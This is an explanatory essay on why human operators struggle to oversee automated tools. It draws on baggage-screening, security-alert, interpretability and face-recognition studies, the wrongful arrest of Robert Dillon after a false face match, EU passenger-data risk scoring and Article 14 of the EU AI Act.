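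Task difficulty also affects both errors. An operator who can judge the evidence herself can confirm a true alarm and notice a miss, as most screeners did with recognisable bombs. An operator who can't is objectively helpless and has to rely on how often the tool is right. When threats are rare, this leads her to doubt its alarms and trust it when it gives no alarm.

Heavy workload has a similar effect. Huegli and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people ignored more alarms under a high workload, and others in which they made more omission errors while multitasking. In a SOC, workload alone can make compliance look low, because analysts may leave alerts unopened without having decided that the tool is wrong. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. Overloaded teams may also welcome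 a tool that closes alerts for them but have little time to check what it closed. According to Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), 79% of SOCs use AI tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Elastic, which sells security software, warns that the outputs of such tools can go unchallenged.

Operators also differ in how much raw evidence they see. A screener sees the X-ray image whether or not the detector raises an alarm, so she can catch a threat it misses. An analyst working through a queue of alerts sees nothing when a detection tool misses an attack. She can find it only by searching the logs on her own initiative or hearing about it from someone else, as happened with four of the 11 successful attacks on the supercomputing centre. The way her job is organised makes her rely almost completely on the tool, however sceptical she may be.

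Some airport screeners may soon be in the same position. In April 2026, Passenger Terminal Today reported that a Smiths Detection weapon detector had received European certification for "alarm-only" screening, in which operators look only at bags that the system flags. This should save a great deal of work, but no screener will check a bag if the system misses the weapon in it. The loss of security depends on how many of these weapons screeners would have found. If the experiments with explosives detectors are a guide, screeners would have caught most of the missed threats that were easy to recognise, but fewer than one in five of those hidden inside electronics in a full bag.

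## Why simple and explained tools are still hard to oversee

A better view of a tool often does little to help an operator tell a true alarm from a false one. Researchers have tried simpler rules, visible weights and written explanations with each verdict, mostly with disappointing results. Seeing how a simple tool works helps people predict what it will do, but it helps much less with noticing when the tool is wrong, and sometimes makes them worse at this.

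### The impossible task

Bainbridge explained why a person may struggle to oversee a computer even when engineers can fully specify its decisions. The computer can make these decisions faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, so the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules. She can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for these decisions, her judgement of what is acceptable isn't good enough either.

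Bainbridge made an early version of the case for simple, transparent tools. She argued that operators can monitor the details of a computer's decisions only if it uses methods and criteria they can follow, at a rate they can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. Otherwise, operators who disagree with a decision can't trace back through the computer's steps to see how far they agree.

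The argument fits some security tasks better than others. Speed matters less than in a chemical plant, because a bag or an alert can wait briefly for the operator. Complexity matters a great deal for a neural network, but not for the one-line scanner program described earlier, since anyone can confirm that 41 is above 40.

The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a computer can be better than people on average and still be worse on cases that someone can identify. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI judge whether 1,918 sentences written by a chatbot were accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and the majority vote of the human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right on only 60.5%, while the human majority was right on 71.3%. Using the human verdict for those sentences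 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

So people can answer Bainbridge's question of which decisions to accept if the tool reports a meaningful confidence level and they have their own way of judging the case. Jain's raters, for example, could search the web. An operator who sees only a red frame or a score has neither a meaningful confidence level nor a separate way to judge the case.

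### Seeing the rule and seeing the evidence

An operator can check that a tool followed its rule and still not know whether its answer was right. Suppose the one-line scanner frames two bags, each with a density reading of 47. One contains explosive and the other a large cheese. An operator who knows the threshold is 40 can confirm that the program worked properly both times, but she has no reason to treat the bags differently without more information, such as an X-ray image that shows a detonator next to one of the blocks.

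If the screener sees only the tool's frames, every framed bag is equally likely to contain a bomb as far as she can tell, and that likelihood is the tool's positive predictive value (PPV). She can accept all the alarms or dismiss them all, depending on how bad a missed bomb is compared with a needless search. Even if the tool's rule is simple, she can only guess which alarms are right.

She would learn more from the reading itself than from the rule. Suppose that readings average 25 for harmless bags and 50 for bags with explosives, and that each group's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A frame is then about 13 times as common among bags with explosives as among harmless ones. A reading of 41 is only 2.4 times as common, while a reading of 60 is about 280 times as common. If she could see the readings, she could concentrate on the stronger alarms.

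But software could sort the alarms by their readings just as well. The operator adds something only if she has evidence the tool didn't use or interprets the same evidence better.

| What the operator sees | What she can check |
|---|---|
| The frame | Nothing about this particular bag |
| The frame and the rule | What sort of bag sets off the tool in general |
| The frame, the rule and the reading | Whether the tool followed its rule, and how close the call was |
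| The frame and the X-ray image | Whether the object looks like a threat |

The last row depends on her being able to interpret the image. Screeners could do this when a bomb had visible parts, but usually not when it was hidden inside electronics.

### A price model with visible weights

The largest test of whether a visible rule helps people catch mistakes comes from outside security. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a statistical model.

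Every participant saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its size and its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. In the first experiment, the model used either all eight facts or only bathrooms and floor area, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. The researchers built the models to give the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, so only the presentation differed. A fifth group had no model.

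The two-input model was simple enough to work out by hand:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Participants first practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two were trick cases. One, which the researchers had made up, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it at $1,516,000, including $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms. Few buyers would pay that much extra for them in a one-bedroom apartment, but the model did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

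Participants who saw the weights of the two-input model were much better than the other groups at guessing its predictions, by about 0.9 standard deviations (calculated from the reported test statistics). But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with hidden weights, although following it would have improved their estimates.

People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who couldn't. The table shows the size of this difference, again calculated from the test statistics.

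| Experiment | What was different | Shortfall in correction with visible weights (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,250 people) | Original design | 0.19 |
| 2 (750 people) | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 0.34 |
| 3 (1,000 people) | Participants estimated every price before seeing the model | About 0 |
| 4 (397 people) | No guessing of the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| 4 (403 people) | The same, with a warning about the unusual apartment | 0.00 |

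These effects are small. At 0.35 standard deviations, roughly 64% of the people with hidden weights would correct the model more than the average person with visible weights. Still, anyone who hopes that transparency will expose errors would expect people with visible weights to correct the model more.

Seeing a wrong prediction may have done more harm than seeing the model's weights. The other trap was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model priced it at $1.19 million. In the first two experiments, people with any version of the model estimated this apartment's price less accurately than people without one, by almost 0.6 standard deviations.

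### Was it information overload?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons for the effect of visible weights. People may have been too occupied with the numbers to notice the odd layout. They may also have anchored on their own guess of what the model would predict. People who could see the weights guessed the prediction accurately, and so had an inflated price in mind. People with hidden weights tended to guess too low, because they wrongly assumed that the model would account for the layout.

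The fourth experiment tested the first reason while removing the second. Nobody had to guess the model's prediction, and all participants had the two-input model. Half saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take this into account. Without the message, participants who could see the model's weights again corrected it less than those who could not, but this difference disappeared when the message was shown. The result was similar for a second made-up apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, though a small and statistically uncertain difference of 0.16 remained with the message.

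This is good evidence that people who could see the weights missed something they could have noticed, but weaker evidence that too much information was the cause. The two-input model added only three numbers to the screen, which is within ordinary working-memory limits. If overload were the only cause, the mistake should have been much harder to notice in the eight-input model with visible weights, but the number of inputs had no strong effect on this. Another possibility is that the formula made the price look justified, since it adds $350,000 for each of the three bathrooms. The warning would have weakened that impression too.

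Every participant could see the bedroom count, which was the evidence they needed. Those who saw the two-input formula could also have worked out that the model ignored bedrooms. The experiment therefore tested the job that Bainbridge says is left to the monitor, judging whether the output looks acceptable. Showing people the rule made them slightly worse at it.

The participants weren't experts, and they worked with one kind of model on one task. Visible weights can still be useful. The researchers used them to see that the model would overvalue bathrooms, and designed the trap apartments accordingly. An engineer with an afternoon to study a model can find where it will fail in the same way, but an operator with 15 seconds per bag needs someone else to have done this beforehand.

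### Telling people where the detector fails

If engineers know where a tool fails, they can tell its operators. *Some cues are more equal than others* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2020) tested this with simulated baggage screening. The participants were 120 psychology students rather than working screeners, so they looked only for guns and knives, which people can recognise without training. A simulated detector framed any suspicious object in red and displayed "Target", or displayed "No target" if it found nothing.

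The researchers told all the students that the detector was sometimes wrong. They also briefly explained to half of them that it can mistake a harmless object for a weapon because the two look alike. All the students then practised on 32 images with feedback and judged 256 more without feedback.

The explanation did not improve detection, and it had no significant effect on how much the students trusted the detector or how often they followed it. Students who received it took longer to report a weapon, averaging 1.59 seconds instead of 1.37. With a less reliable version of the detector, they also took about a second longer over bags without a weapon. The only benefit was that students felt less workload in the one condition where the detector was unreliable and its mistakes were obvious.

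The kind of mistake the detector made mattered much more. For some students, its false alarms marked objects that looked a bit like weapons, such as a bag support that resembled a gun, while for others they marked things like plastic boxes. Sensitivity (d′) was 2.14 in the first group and 2.57 in the second.

This probably also explains why the warning failed. A student who knows that bag supports can fool the detector still has to decide whether the object in the frame is a bag support, and the warning didn't help her interpret the image. The researchers suggest that longer, interactive training with examples of wrongly framed objects might work better, and they suggest testing it with real screeners.

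People who know that a tool makes mistakes can also misjudge how many it makes. Students with the more reliable detector, which was right 91% of the time, underestimated its reliability by about 20 percentage points on average.

### Analysts with the evidence in front of them

An operator who has the evidence may still not find the part that matters. Moosmann and colleagues gave their 12 analysts the logs, tools and database of the organisation's machines that they used every day. The analysts had 30 minutes for six real cases. They got 83% of their verdicts right but only 39% of their explanations. Both the verdict and the explanation were right in 31% of all 72 decisions, counting missing explanations as failures.

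| Case | Correct verdicts (out of 12) | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan by the organisation's own server (false alarm) | 12 | 8 |
| Software developers' normal traffic (false alarm) | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server (true alarm) | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection (false alarm) | 9 | 2 |
| Unstable Wi-Fi connection (false alarm) | 9 | 3 |
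| Malicious script (true alarm) | 10 | 4 |

(The explanations in the table add up to 23, but the paper's totals give 22.)

Four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who always answered "false" would have been right 67% of the time. The analysts did better than that and recognised most of the true alarms. But some of their reasons only repeated the tool's output, and such reasons would justify accepting any alarm, including a false one. For the blocked connection, a few gave the name of the alert, "Suspected Botnet", as their explanation. For the malicious script, some wrote that the security software had recognised it as malicious.

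Nearly everyone recognized the developers' traffic as harmless, and some confirmed that it just felt normal. The real cause was a firewall rule specific to the developers' part of the network. An attacker who took over a developer's computer might produce traffic that feels just as normal.

Analysts often complained of missing information, but nearly all of what they asked for was in the logs or the database. They had trouble finding it in the time available. The Windows case alone contained 31,518 logged events. The three analysts who did best had different professional backgrounds but similar methods. They compared several fields in the log, looked up the machines in the database and searched for related events. One of the weakest finished in 18 minutes and expressed high confidence without looking at the details of the alerts.

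The low score for explanations may understate the analysts' understanding. They had about five minutes per case, couldn't talk to colleagues and weren't used to writing out their reasons. Some may have known the cause but explained it badly. The markers also had to decide how specific an explanation should be, and they initially agreed on 82% of their judgements.

### Explanations from the tool

Newer tools can generate an explanation for each verdict, but recent experiments suggest that people often treat an explanation as a reason to agree. This could reduce the help that explanations should give operators who have trouble finding the relevant evidence themselves.

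In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims. The AI was wrong about half of them. All participants saw its verdict and a certainty percentage, and could click to read the two documents it had used. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, and another got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

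| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened all the evidence documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. Participants who saw explanations liked them and found them helpful, but were no better at rejecting wrong verdicts and were less likely to read all the evidence. In every group, participants could tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and they most often named the documents as the basis for their decisions. Reading a document took one click and was part of the task, so people with a queue of alerts would probably read less.

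Jain and colleagues compared explanations and evidence more directly. They showed different groups of raters different parts of their AI's output for the 280 sentences where it was least confident.

Raters who saw only the AI's search results and selected quotations did better than unaided raters when the AI was right (79.3% correct, against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, at 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so the fullest explanation did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

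This is partly because the AI's explanation supported its verdict whether or not the verdict was correct. Quotations from a website can contradict the verdict, which an explanation written to support it seldom does. But the AI chose the quotations, so they weren't fully independent, and a biased selection could also mislead people.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with more experienced raters, whose unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. Evidence alone no longer improved the raters' results on the hard sentences, and the full output with a confidence score made those results worse. Experienced security analysts may be more like these raters than like the beginners.

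In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people worked on 122 questions about which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped them when the model was right, but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that interfaces with explanations increased over-reliance, partly because people felt they understood the AI better and trusted it more. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians in which explanations did not help them recognise that an AI tool was biased.

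*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations added nothing beyond the AI's prediction. It also cites research suggesting that whether people can verify a claim themselves predicts their reliance on AI better than whether they receive an explanation. This fits the distinction between rule and evidence. An explanation should help when it points the operator to something she can check, but do little when she has to take it on trust. If the explanation is a language model's written reasoning, it may also omit what drove the verdict.

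Security tools' explanations often leave out what analysts need to know. Many explanation methods list how much each input, such as a port number or the size of a data transfer, contributed to the tool's score. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on alert screening, these lists often don't match the concepts analysts work with. In the case of the developers' traffic, the missing fact was the purpose of that part of the network. If the tool didn't have that information, even a perfect account of its reasoning would have left it out.

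According to the survey, counterfactual explanations, which show what would have changed the tool's verdict, are more promising for security analysts. For example, an analyst who learns that an alert would not have fired if the traffic had come from a registered scanner knows to check whether the machine is an unregistered scanner. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), an experiment with AI assistants for security analysts, also recommends counterfactuals for experienced staff. It found that the style of explanation affected how accurate people's decisions were, how well their trust matched the tool's quality and how hard they had to work. A poor result for one type therefore doesn't mean that all types work poorly.

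### Human experts are opaque too

Some philosophers think critics make too much of opacity. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises: that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that these systems should be more transparent.

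Moosmann's results give the first premise some support, since most of the analysts' explanations were wrong or vague even when their verdicts were right. An experienced screener may also be unable to say why a bag looked suspicious. Employers judge such people largely by their results, and they could judge a tool the same way. If a detector finds 75% of bombs and flags 9% of harmless bags in a fair test, an airport can decide whether to buy it without understanding its weights.

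Hill disputes the argument, and *Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh) defends higher standards of transparency for algorithms in certain situations. For oversight, the second premise is the more doubtful one. The opacity of human reasoning may be a good reason to let a tool make a decision that a person used to make, but it doesn't help an operator catch the tool's mistakes.

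Operators also need a current record of the tool's performance, but vendors may not disclose error rates, and changes to thresholds can make an existing record outdated. Real threats are too rare for an airport to learn a detector's hit rate from daily use, so it has to rely on tests with simulated threats, which may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

Even a perfect record only describes a group of cases. If 27% of a detector's alarms are true, that is the right starting estimate for any framed bag, but it can't help the operator decide which framed bags to clear. Separate figures for laptops, shoes and food would help if the rates differ. But she would face the same problem among framed laptops, and each smaller group would have fewer test cases from which to estimate the rate.

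An operator can at least ask a human colleague what he saw and compare his answer, which may be wrong, with the image. The surest way to settle a single alarm is to get evidence independent of the tool. A screener can have the bag opened, and an analyst can phone the person who runs the server. A border officer who doubts a traveller's risk score may have no such evidence to check.

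## Human checks on face matches and risk scores

A police officer who doubts a face match can compare the two photographs herself. But the search software picks out the strangers who look most like the person in her image, so she gets the hardest comparisons in the database. A border officer with a risk score often has nothing to check it against. Laws in several countries still rely on a human check in both situations.

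### The lookalike effect

A face search compares one photograph, called the probe, with every photograph in a database and gives each a similarity score. The false match rate is the chance that photographs of two different people will score above the search's threshold. The number of wrong faces to expect is therefore

lookalikes per search = photographs in the database × false match rate

With a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 10 million photographs produces about 10 false matches, whether or not the person sought is in the database. A list that includes him has about 11 faces instead of about 10, so the officer can't tell from its length whether he is on it. If half of all searches were for someone in the database and the software never missed him, about one listed face in 21 would be the right one.

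| Photographs searched | Lookalikes at one false match in a million | Lookalikes at one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.1 |
| 19 million | 19 | 0.19 |

The last row gives the approximate size of the British police's national collection of custody photographs, which officers search about 25,000 times a month. According to the British government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on its search algorithm, the search returned the right person more than 99% of the time when that person's photograph was in the database searched. This hit rate doesn't measure the chance that a given face on an investigator's list is the right one.

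The formula is only a rough guide, because a false match rate is an average. Algorithms falsely match two people of the same age, sex and race more often than two people picked at random, and a blurred probe image can make many more faces look like plausible matches.

NPL (2025), a report by the British laboratory that tests these systems, describes two settings that determine which faces the operator sees. One sets how many of the top matches the search returns, and the other sets how similar a face must be to appear. Slides from a September 2025 talk by Grother, who evaluates face recognition for the US government, give an example with eight candidates scored from 3.142 down to 0.016. An operator given a fixed list of eight sees them all, but with a threshold of 3.0 she sees only the first, because the second scored 2.998.

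A fixed-length list always gives the police someone to suspect, even if the culprit has never been photographed. A search with a threshold can return an empty list, but a strict threshold will also drop the right person when the probe image is poor. British police faced this trade-off in 2024, after tests showed that their algorithm produced more false matches for some demographic groups. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that they raised the threshold, which reduced both false positives and successful matches, then lowered it again within the month after users complained.

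Searching a small database largely avoids the problem of lookalikes. Live systems usually compare each face with a watchlist far smaller than a national database, so they should produce far fewer lookalikes per face. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* describes a 2026 trial of a live system in which police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 passing faces and got 209 alerts, eight of which they reported as incorrect. By that count, about 96% of the alerts were right.

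### Passport officers and candidate lists

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) measured how well people pick the right face from such a list. The researchers worked with the Australian Passport Office, whose staff search for applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the applicant's face or answer that it wasn't there.

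| | People tested | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Half of the lists contained no match, so answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly better than the passport officers. That score is too generous, because always answering "not there" would have caught no fraud, but the comparison shows how unreliable the officers' choices were. The officers had worked in the passport office for eight years on average, and those with longer service did no better. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

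An earlier experiment by Bruce and colleagues, with ten faces per list, found an error rate of only 30%. Part of the gap comes from ageing, since the applicants' earlier passport photographs were often many years old. But ageing can't explain why people wrongly picked someone from lists that didn't include the applicant. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the software, which finds closer lookalikes among a million faces than a researcher can find in a small collection. They didn't test this directly by comparing lists from large and small databases.

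The examiners did better because they picked the wrong person less often. When the applicant was in the list, they were as likely as anyone else to answer that he wasn't. We can't tell from the study whether training made them better or whether people with a talent for faces were more likely to become examiners. With only seven examiners, the size of their advantage is also uncertain.

Fraud is much rarer in real applications than in the experiment. White and colleagues cite an estimate of one fraudulent application in 400. An officer who checks 60 lists a day, the average in this office, would see a real match about once every seven working days. If she picked someone from half of the lists without a match, she would accuse about 200 honest applicants for each fraudulent one she had a chance to catch. In practice she would probably learn to answer "not there" more often, as searchers do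 when targets are rare, and miss more frauds.

Matching a photograph to a person at the counter is also difficult. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed somebody else, even though no algorithm had selected these as lookalikes.

### Seeing the verdict first

An officer who reviews a match usually knows what the software concluded. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how much this changes the officer's judgement. They gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces, and analysed the answers of 343. One group saw only the faces. The others saw a label beside each pair, "same person" or "different people", and were told that either a computer or another person had made this decision. Each pair was labelled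 "same person" in half of the labelled booklets and "different people" in the other half, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

| Label | Different people judged the same | Same person recognised | d′ | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The differences in sensitivity (d′) were within the margin of error, but the labels changed the criterion. Volunteers could tell matching faces from mismatched ones about as well as before, but they needed less resemblance to call a pair the same person when it was already labelled that way. This makes it unlikely that the labels simply distracted them from the faces, as Fysh and Bindemann had suggested after a similar experiment. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* notes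 that people in that earlier study followed the labels even though the researchers had told them not to.

The shift was modest. If the labels had come from an accurate algorithm, volunteers should have followed them much more than they did, as should the people in the face-matching experiments that Bartlett and colleagues reanalysed. But even a small shift can be too large when the tool is wrong. Accepting 25% of lookalikes instead of 17% is a serious problem for a reviewer whose only task is to catch false matches.

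Volunteers were more likely to distrust other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than a computer's (8%), but labels from the two sources influenced them equally. A second officer who knows that a colleague has confirmed a match is therefore open to the same bias as the first.

Barragan and colleagues later replicated the effect and found it stronger when masks covered part of the face, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, a 2025 experiment closer to police work, had participants act as examiners and compare a culprit's photograph with three candidates. In one task, each candidate came with a randomly assigned confidence score of high, medium or low, and in the other, with a randomly assigned biographical detail, such as a record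 of similar crimes. As the title indicates, this information biased both how the faces looked to participants and whom they chose. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance*, also from 2025, found that people rely on the tool more when they are hurried, as they often are at borders.

### The arrest of Robert Dillon

In August 2024, Florida deputies arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child in a town he says he had never visited. The account below combines Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. Much of it comes from Dillon's lawsuit, and the police may dispute his allegations.

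1. Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man allegedly tried to get a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer watched the security footage but took no copy. Instead, the officer photographed the screen with a phone, which gave a grainy image of a face partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.
2. The lead investigator compared the pictures with jail booking photographs and the sex offender registry and found no match.
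3. Weeks later he sent them to other agencies. A search of a Florida face database listed Dillon among the possible matches, and the police report gave the software's confidence as 93%.
4. The investigator checked whether licence plate readers had seen Dillon's vehicles in Jacksonville Beach within 48 hours of the incident. They had not. In December, Dillon denied any involvement.
5. The investigator applied for an arrest warrant and, according to the lawsuit, left out evidence in Dillon's favour.
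6. Deputies arrested Dillon at his home in Fort Myers, about 300 miles from the restaurant, and held him overnight. More than two months later, prosecutors dropped the charges after his lawyer showed that he had been at work that day.

The plate search was a sensible check because it could have produced evidence against the match. The result was weak evidence because Dillon could have travelled in someone else's car, but the investigator does not seem to have looked for anything stronger. The man had collected a meal ordered in advance, which suggests an account with a name and a payment card. The restaurant's manager recognised him as a regular customer, which would be unlikely for someone who lived 300 miles away. According to the lawsuit, the police never asked McDonald's for the order records, looked for footage of earlier visits or sought Dillon's phone location.

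The 93% probably made these steps seem unnecessary. But the database held tens of millions of photographs at its peak, and even a false match rate of one in a million would produce 20 lookalikes from 20 million photographs. A poor picture of a screen would presumably produce more. Comparing the faces again could not have settled the matter, because Dillon was on the list for his resemblance to the suspect. A photo line-up held after a face search is weakened by the same problem, because the witness sees a suspect whom the software chose for looking like the culprit.

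### How often this happens

As of June 2026, Dillon was at least the fifteenth person whom US police were publicly known to have wrongly arrested because of a false face match, and the count has probably risen since. Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reported at least nine documented cases in March, so the total depends on what counts as documented. In October, McConvey's (2026) *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* described arrests in which officers had treated candidates from a search as grounds for arrest.

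These numbers can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many US searches lead to an arrest, and a wrongly arrested person may never learn that software suggested his name. But the cases show that innocent people can spend a long time in jail before anyone corrects the mistake. Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state her lawsuit says she had never visited.

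In one case, a police officer rejected better evidence than the face match. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes the arrest of Jason Killinger in 2023, after a casino's system matched him to a man it had banned. Killinger carried several identity documents with a different name from the banned man's, including a driving licence with his photograph. The officer suspected that Killinger had conspired with someone at the licensing department to obtain them. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

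Many police forces already have rules against relying on a face match alone. The department in Florence, Kentucky, treats a match only as a lead, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio. The department arrested him in 2024 for a cheque fraud at a bank he had not been in. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge allowed the suit to go ahead in November 2026 and held that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to shield the detective from personal liability.

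British rules go further than most by requiring a trained operator to review the search results and an investigator to then check the match and look for other evidence before acting. The police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that this doesn't always happen. In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the national database, about a third didn't know that a face match doesn't count as evidence of identity. Nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any training on face recognition in the past year. Inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. More might come to light if every force audited its searches as required. Twelve forces had audited at least the required number, but 22 had sent in incomplete audit figures or none.

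### Risk scores

The police in the Dillon case could have checked the match against order records, because a crime had taken place and left traces. A risk score usually concerns something that hasn't happened yet, or that nobody knows about.

European Union law requires airlines to send governments each passenger's booking data, such as the route, payment details, baggage and travel companions. A special unit in each country then uses an automated system to check passengers against databases of wanted people and stolen documents, and to look for combinations of details that the authorities associate with terrorism or serious crime.

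A reviewer can check a database hit fairly well. If the computer has matched a common name, she can compare dates of birth and passport numbers. A match to a pattern is harder to check. Suppose a rule flags passengers who book within a day of departure, pay in cash and carry no luggage on a route that drug couriers use. She can confirm that a passenger did all these things, but a man flying to his father's funeral may have done them too, and she often has only the booking data that triggered the alert. Stopping and searching him would produce new evidence, but if he is innocent, her review should spare him the search.

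When a risk score fails to flag an offender, the mistake is very hard to detect. An employer can test a screener by sending someone through with a dummy bomb. Testing a risk score in the same way would require a realistic fake booking, which is hard to create without knowing what real offenders' bookings look like.

The EU's Court of Justice examined this system in June 2022, in case C-817/19, after the Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged Belgium's passenger data law. The Court upheld the EU rules but interpreted them narrowly. It noted that in 2018 and 2019, individual human review had found that at least five out of six automated matches were wrong. It required staff to review every match individually, using objective criteria that their government must set. It also required the authorities who receive the results to give the human review preference over the automated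 result where the two conflict.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention, because the law requires the criteria to be fixed in advance. Its second reason was that AI systems are opaque, so a reviewer might be unable to find out why the program had flagged a passenger. That would make the review pointless and could deprive the passenger of an effective appeal in court.

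The first reason doesn't obviously apply to a neural network that engineers train once and then freeze, but the second does, because a frozen network is as hard to interpret as one that keeps learning. Governments that want to use a frozen network could argue that the ruling permits it, but they would still have to explain how staff can review its matches.

The five-in-six figure shows that human reviewers don't always simply approve risk assessments. Their review prevented a great many unjustified referrals. However, the figure combines easy corrections, such as two people with the same name, with judgements about patterns, and it doesn't show how many of the matches that reviewers upheld were right. The readable criteria that the Court prefers also solve only part of the problem. They let a reviewer explain to the funeral passenger why he was flagged, and he can contest the three criteria,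 but the reviewer still can't tell whether he is a courier.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 turns human oversight into a general duty for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those that police and border authorities use to identify people or assess the risk they pose. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

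- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

These duties apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

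Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which covers searching for an unknown person's face but not checking a traveller against her own passport at a gate. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive the second check if lawmakers consider it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do the most harm.

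Howard and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of what a second reviewer could add. With a "same person" label, volunteers accepted 25% of the pairs that showed different people. If two reviewers erred independently, both would accept only about 6% of these pairs, but both would confirm just 52% of the true matches, compared with 72% for one reviewer. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a close lookalike tends to fool both reviewers, and smaller still if the second reviewer knew the first one's answer. The word "separately" in Article 14 therefore matters, and authorities could apply it by hiding each reviewer's verdict from the other.

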